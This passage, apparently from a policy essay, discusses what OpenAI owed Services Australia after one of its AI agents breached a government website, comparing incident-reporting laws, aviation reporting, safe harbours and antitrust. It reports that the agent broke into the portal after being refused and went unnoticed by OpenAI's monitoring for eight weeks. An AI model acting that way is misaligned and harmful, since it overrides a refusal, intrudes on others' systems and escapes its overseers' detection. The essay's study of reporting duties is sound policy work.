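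OpenAI owed Services Australia a notice within a day or two of 12 August, naming the website, the date and whatever it had established so far, but it waited 29 days. Until the agency heard, it was running a website with a weakness that anyone else might find. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* quotes the Home Affairs Minister, Tony Burke, as saying that AI has cut the time between detecting a weakness and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours.

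OpenAI could justify a few days' delay by the need to rule out a false alarm, but Services Australia confirmed the weakness five days after the email arrived. OpenAI has since apologised. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

OpenAI also chose a bad way to send the notice. Someone who owes a warning must take reasonable care that it reaches a person who can act on it, which here meant phoning the agency's security chief or Australia's national cyber agency. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met the deputy prime minister about a week before the government received formal notice. The government was responsible for the further delay between its departments.

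The agency itself had the right to this notice, which fits Raz's view that artificial persons can have rights. If the agent had read patients' records, each patient would have had a separate claim to be told. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "minor" for personal privacy. That doesn't excuse the delay, because the agency could not check OpenAI's conclusion until it knew about the incident.

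OpenAI also owed others a warning. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* lists three more government bodies whose systems the agent may have affected, and each needed to check its own systems. Other departments with old systems faced a similar danger. In late September the government ordered them to review those systems urgently, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). If OpenAI had told the national cyber agency in August, the review could have started weeks earlier and in confidence. Public disclosure could have waited until Services Australia had fixed the weakness.

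Other developers could have waited even longer for a report, and OpenAI could reasonably finish its investigation before giving them one. For the shared record of incidents, they need to know why the agent broke in after being refused, and why OpenAI's monitoring missed the break-in for eight weeks. OpenAI could explain both without describing how the agent got into the portal.

### What the law requires

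No law seems to have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. Fischer and Presta say no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, so the US rules come from the states.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police |
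| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The same, with serious cybersecurity breaches included | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

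The thresholds are high. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the American definition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, reports that California officials said even the Hugging Face attack did not meet it. OpenAI did report that attack to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it, because the attack arguably falls outside the Act's definition, and the European Commission's guidance, which counts cybersecurity breaches, is not binding.

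The Medicare breach did not kill or injure anyone, so the American thresholds would have excluded it as well. If the deadlines had applied and run from 12 August, OpenAI's email would have missed New York's on 15 August, the EU code's on 17 August and California's on 27 August.

Even a report filed on time under these rules would have gone to officials in Sacramento, New York or Brussels, and none of the rules would have required OpenAI to send a copy to Services Australia. Privacy laws often require companies to tell people whose personal data has leaked, but no personal data seems to have leaked here. So legislators have done much more to require reports to regulators, which mainly serve the public as a whole, than to require notice to the people affected, who have the clearest individual right.

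Recent American guidance has the same gap. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put a defence official in charge of designing a process for telling the federal government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two other agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. In TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga complains that the document covers the organisations that run the agents but not those the agents break into. His company may profit from that concern, but the document does leave those organisations out. By his account, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October, and about half of them reached an outside party.

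Australia plans to go further. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to say immediately when their models go rogue. The recommendation behind this is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government expects to introduce a bill in 2027 and hasn't settled the reporting deadline.

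### Who sees the reports, and who pays?

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that very few details of how they share information are public.

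Because the agreement is between firms, a hospital or an independent researcher cannot count on seeing what the firms share. The bargain is fair to the members, who all give and receive information, but it does not help an organisation in Services Australia's position. The Forum is an industry non-profit, so its members presumably fund it.

American aviation shares incident reports more openly. After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others use it to report mistakes and near misses. The FAA pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it, because people are more willing to admit mistakes to an organisation that can't punish them. NASA removes names and identifying details, sends out alerts about urgent hazards, and puts the reports in a public database.

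The FAA also gives pilots a reason to report their own mistakes. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally won't fine her or suspend her licence, provided she has a clean record for the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and operators must notify federal investigators of accidents separately.

Confidential reporting suits a shared record of incidents, because its readers need to know what went wrong but not which company was responsible. The people affected by an incident have a complaint against a particular company, so any notice to them needs to name it.

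Anonymity would also be harder to preserve in AI. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a competitor could probably guess who sent a detailed report. Confidential reports from individual employees might be more useful in an AI incident-reporting system, especially if the allegations about the German wiki are true. An employee who thinks her company is hiding something needs somewhere to report it that the company does not control.

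Taxpayers fund the aviation reporting system through the FAA, as they fund the state offices that receive AI reports. The case for making developers fund safety research also supports making them pay for a reporting system. But the charge should not rise with the number of reports, because that would penalize developers for reporting honestly. The Standards Authority that three developers are planning could host the record, but it would have to give outsiders access.

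### Attackers, trade secrets and lawsuits

A report that explains how an agent broke into a system could help a criminal do the same. This is a good reason not to publish the method, at least until the system's owner has fixed the weakness, but not a reason to withhold it from the owner. A developer can give the owner the full details, tell other people at risk enough to protect themselves, and give the public a general description. Some information may still leak, so the full details should go to as few people as possible.

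Trade secrets require a similar division. Services Australia needed to know what the agent had done on its servers, but not how OpenAI had trained the agent. Investigators may need more detail about the model and its training to explain why it misbehaved. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Investigators could read confidential material and publish only their conclusions.

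Liability is a harder problem, because if a report can become evidence in a prosecution, a company's lawyers will advise it to write as little as possible. Australia may make this worse, since its review also suggested considering an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. To limit the problem, the review proposed protecting disclosures by developers and others, and companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. GovAI likewise wants regulators to test safe harbours, which shield a company from penalties if it reports early and candidly.

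A safe harbour should cover only what the government is entitled to give up. The government can waive its own fine, just as the factories that paid for the study could excuse the one that didn't, but it can't waive an injured person's claim to compensation, because that claim belongs to her. A regulator should also refuse protection to a company that reports only after a journalist has called, because the protection is meant to obtain information that would otherwise stay hidden.

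### Does competition law forbid it?

American antitrust law restricts exchanges of information between competitors, who can use it to fix prices or divide up a market. Felstead argues that developers may avoid useful cooperation on safety because they fear an investigation, even if the fear is mistaken. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what the law permits. In joint guidelines in effect from 2000 until 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission recognised that collaboration between competitors could benefit consumers.

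The objection hardly applies to notifying the people affected or reporting to a regulator. When OpenAI tells Services Australia about a break-in, it shares nothing with a competitor. A warning to other developers about a specific danger should also be safe if it contains nothing about prices, customers or release dates.

The antitrust concern applies more strongly to a common record that only developers can read. Felstead lists sharing incidents and near misses among several useful forms of cooperation, and sharing competitively sensitive information among the antitrust concerns. A detailed report might do both, for instance by revealing what a company's unreleased model could do. An independent host could remove such details before other developers saw the report, much as NASA removes pilots' names. Publishing the result would also make it harder for the companies to use the record as cover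 for a private deal.

Developers might want to go further and agree to delay their models after a serious incident. Felstead treats such pauses as another possible form of cooperation, but he also identifies restrictions on output as an antitrust concern. He suggests legislation modelled on existing frameworks for information sharing and joint research, along with clearer guidance from regulators. Developers may need that guidance before they agree on a joint pause, but they can tell someone that an agent has accessed her files without it.
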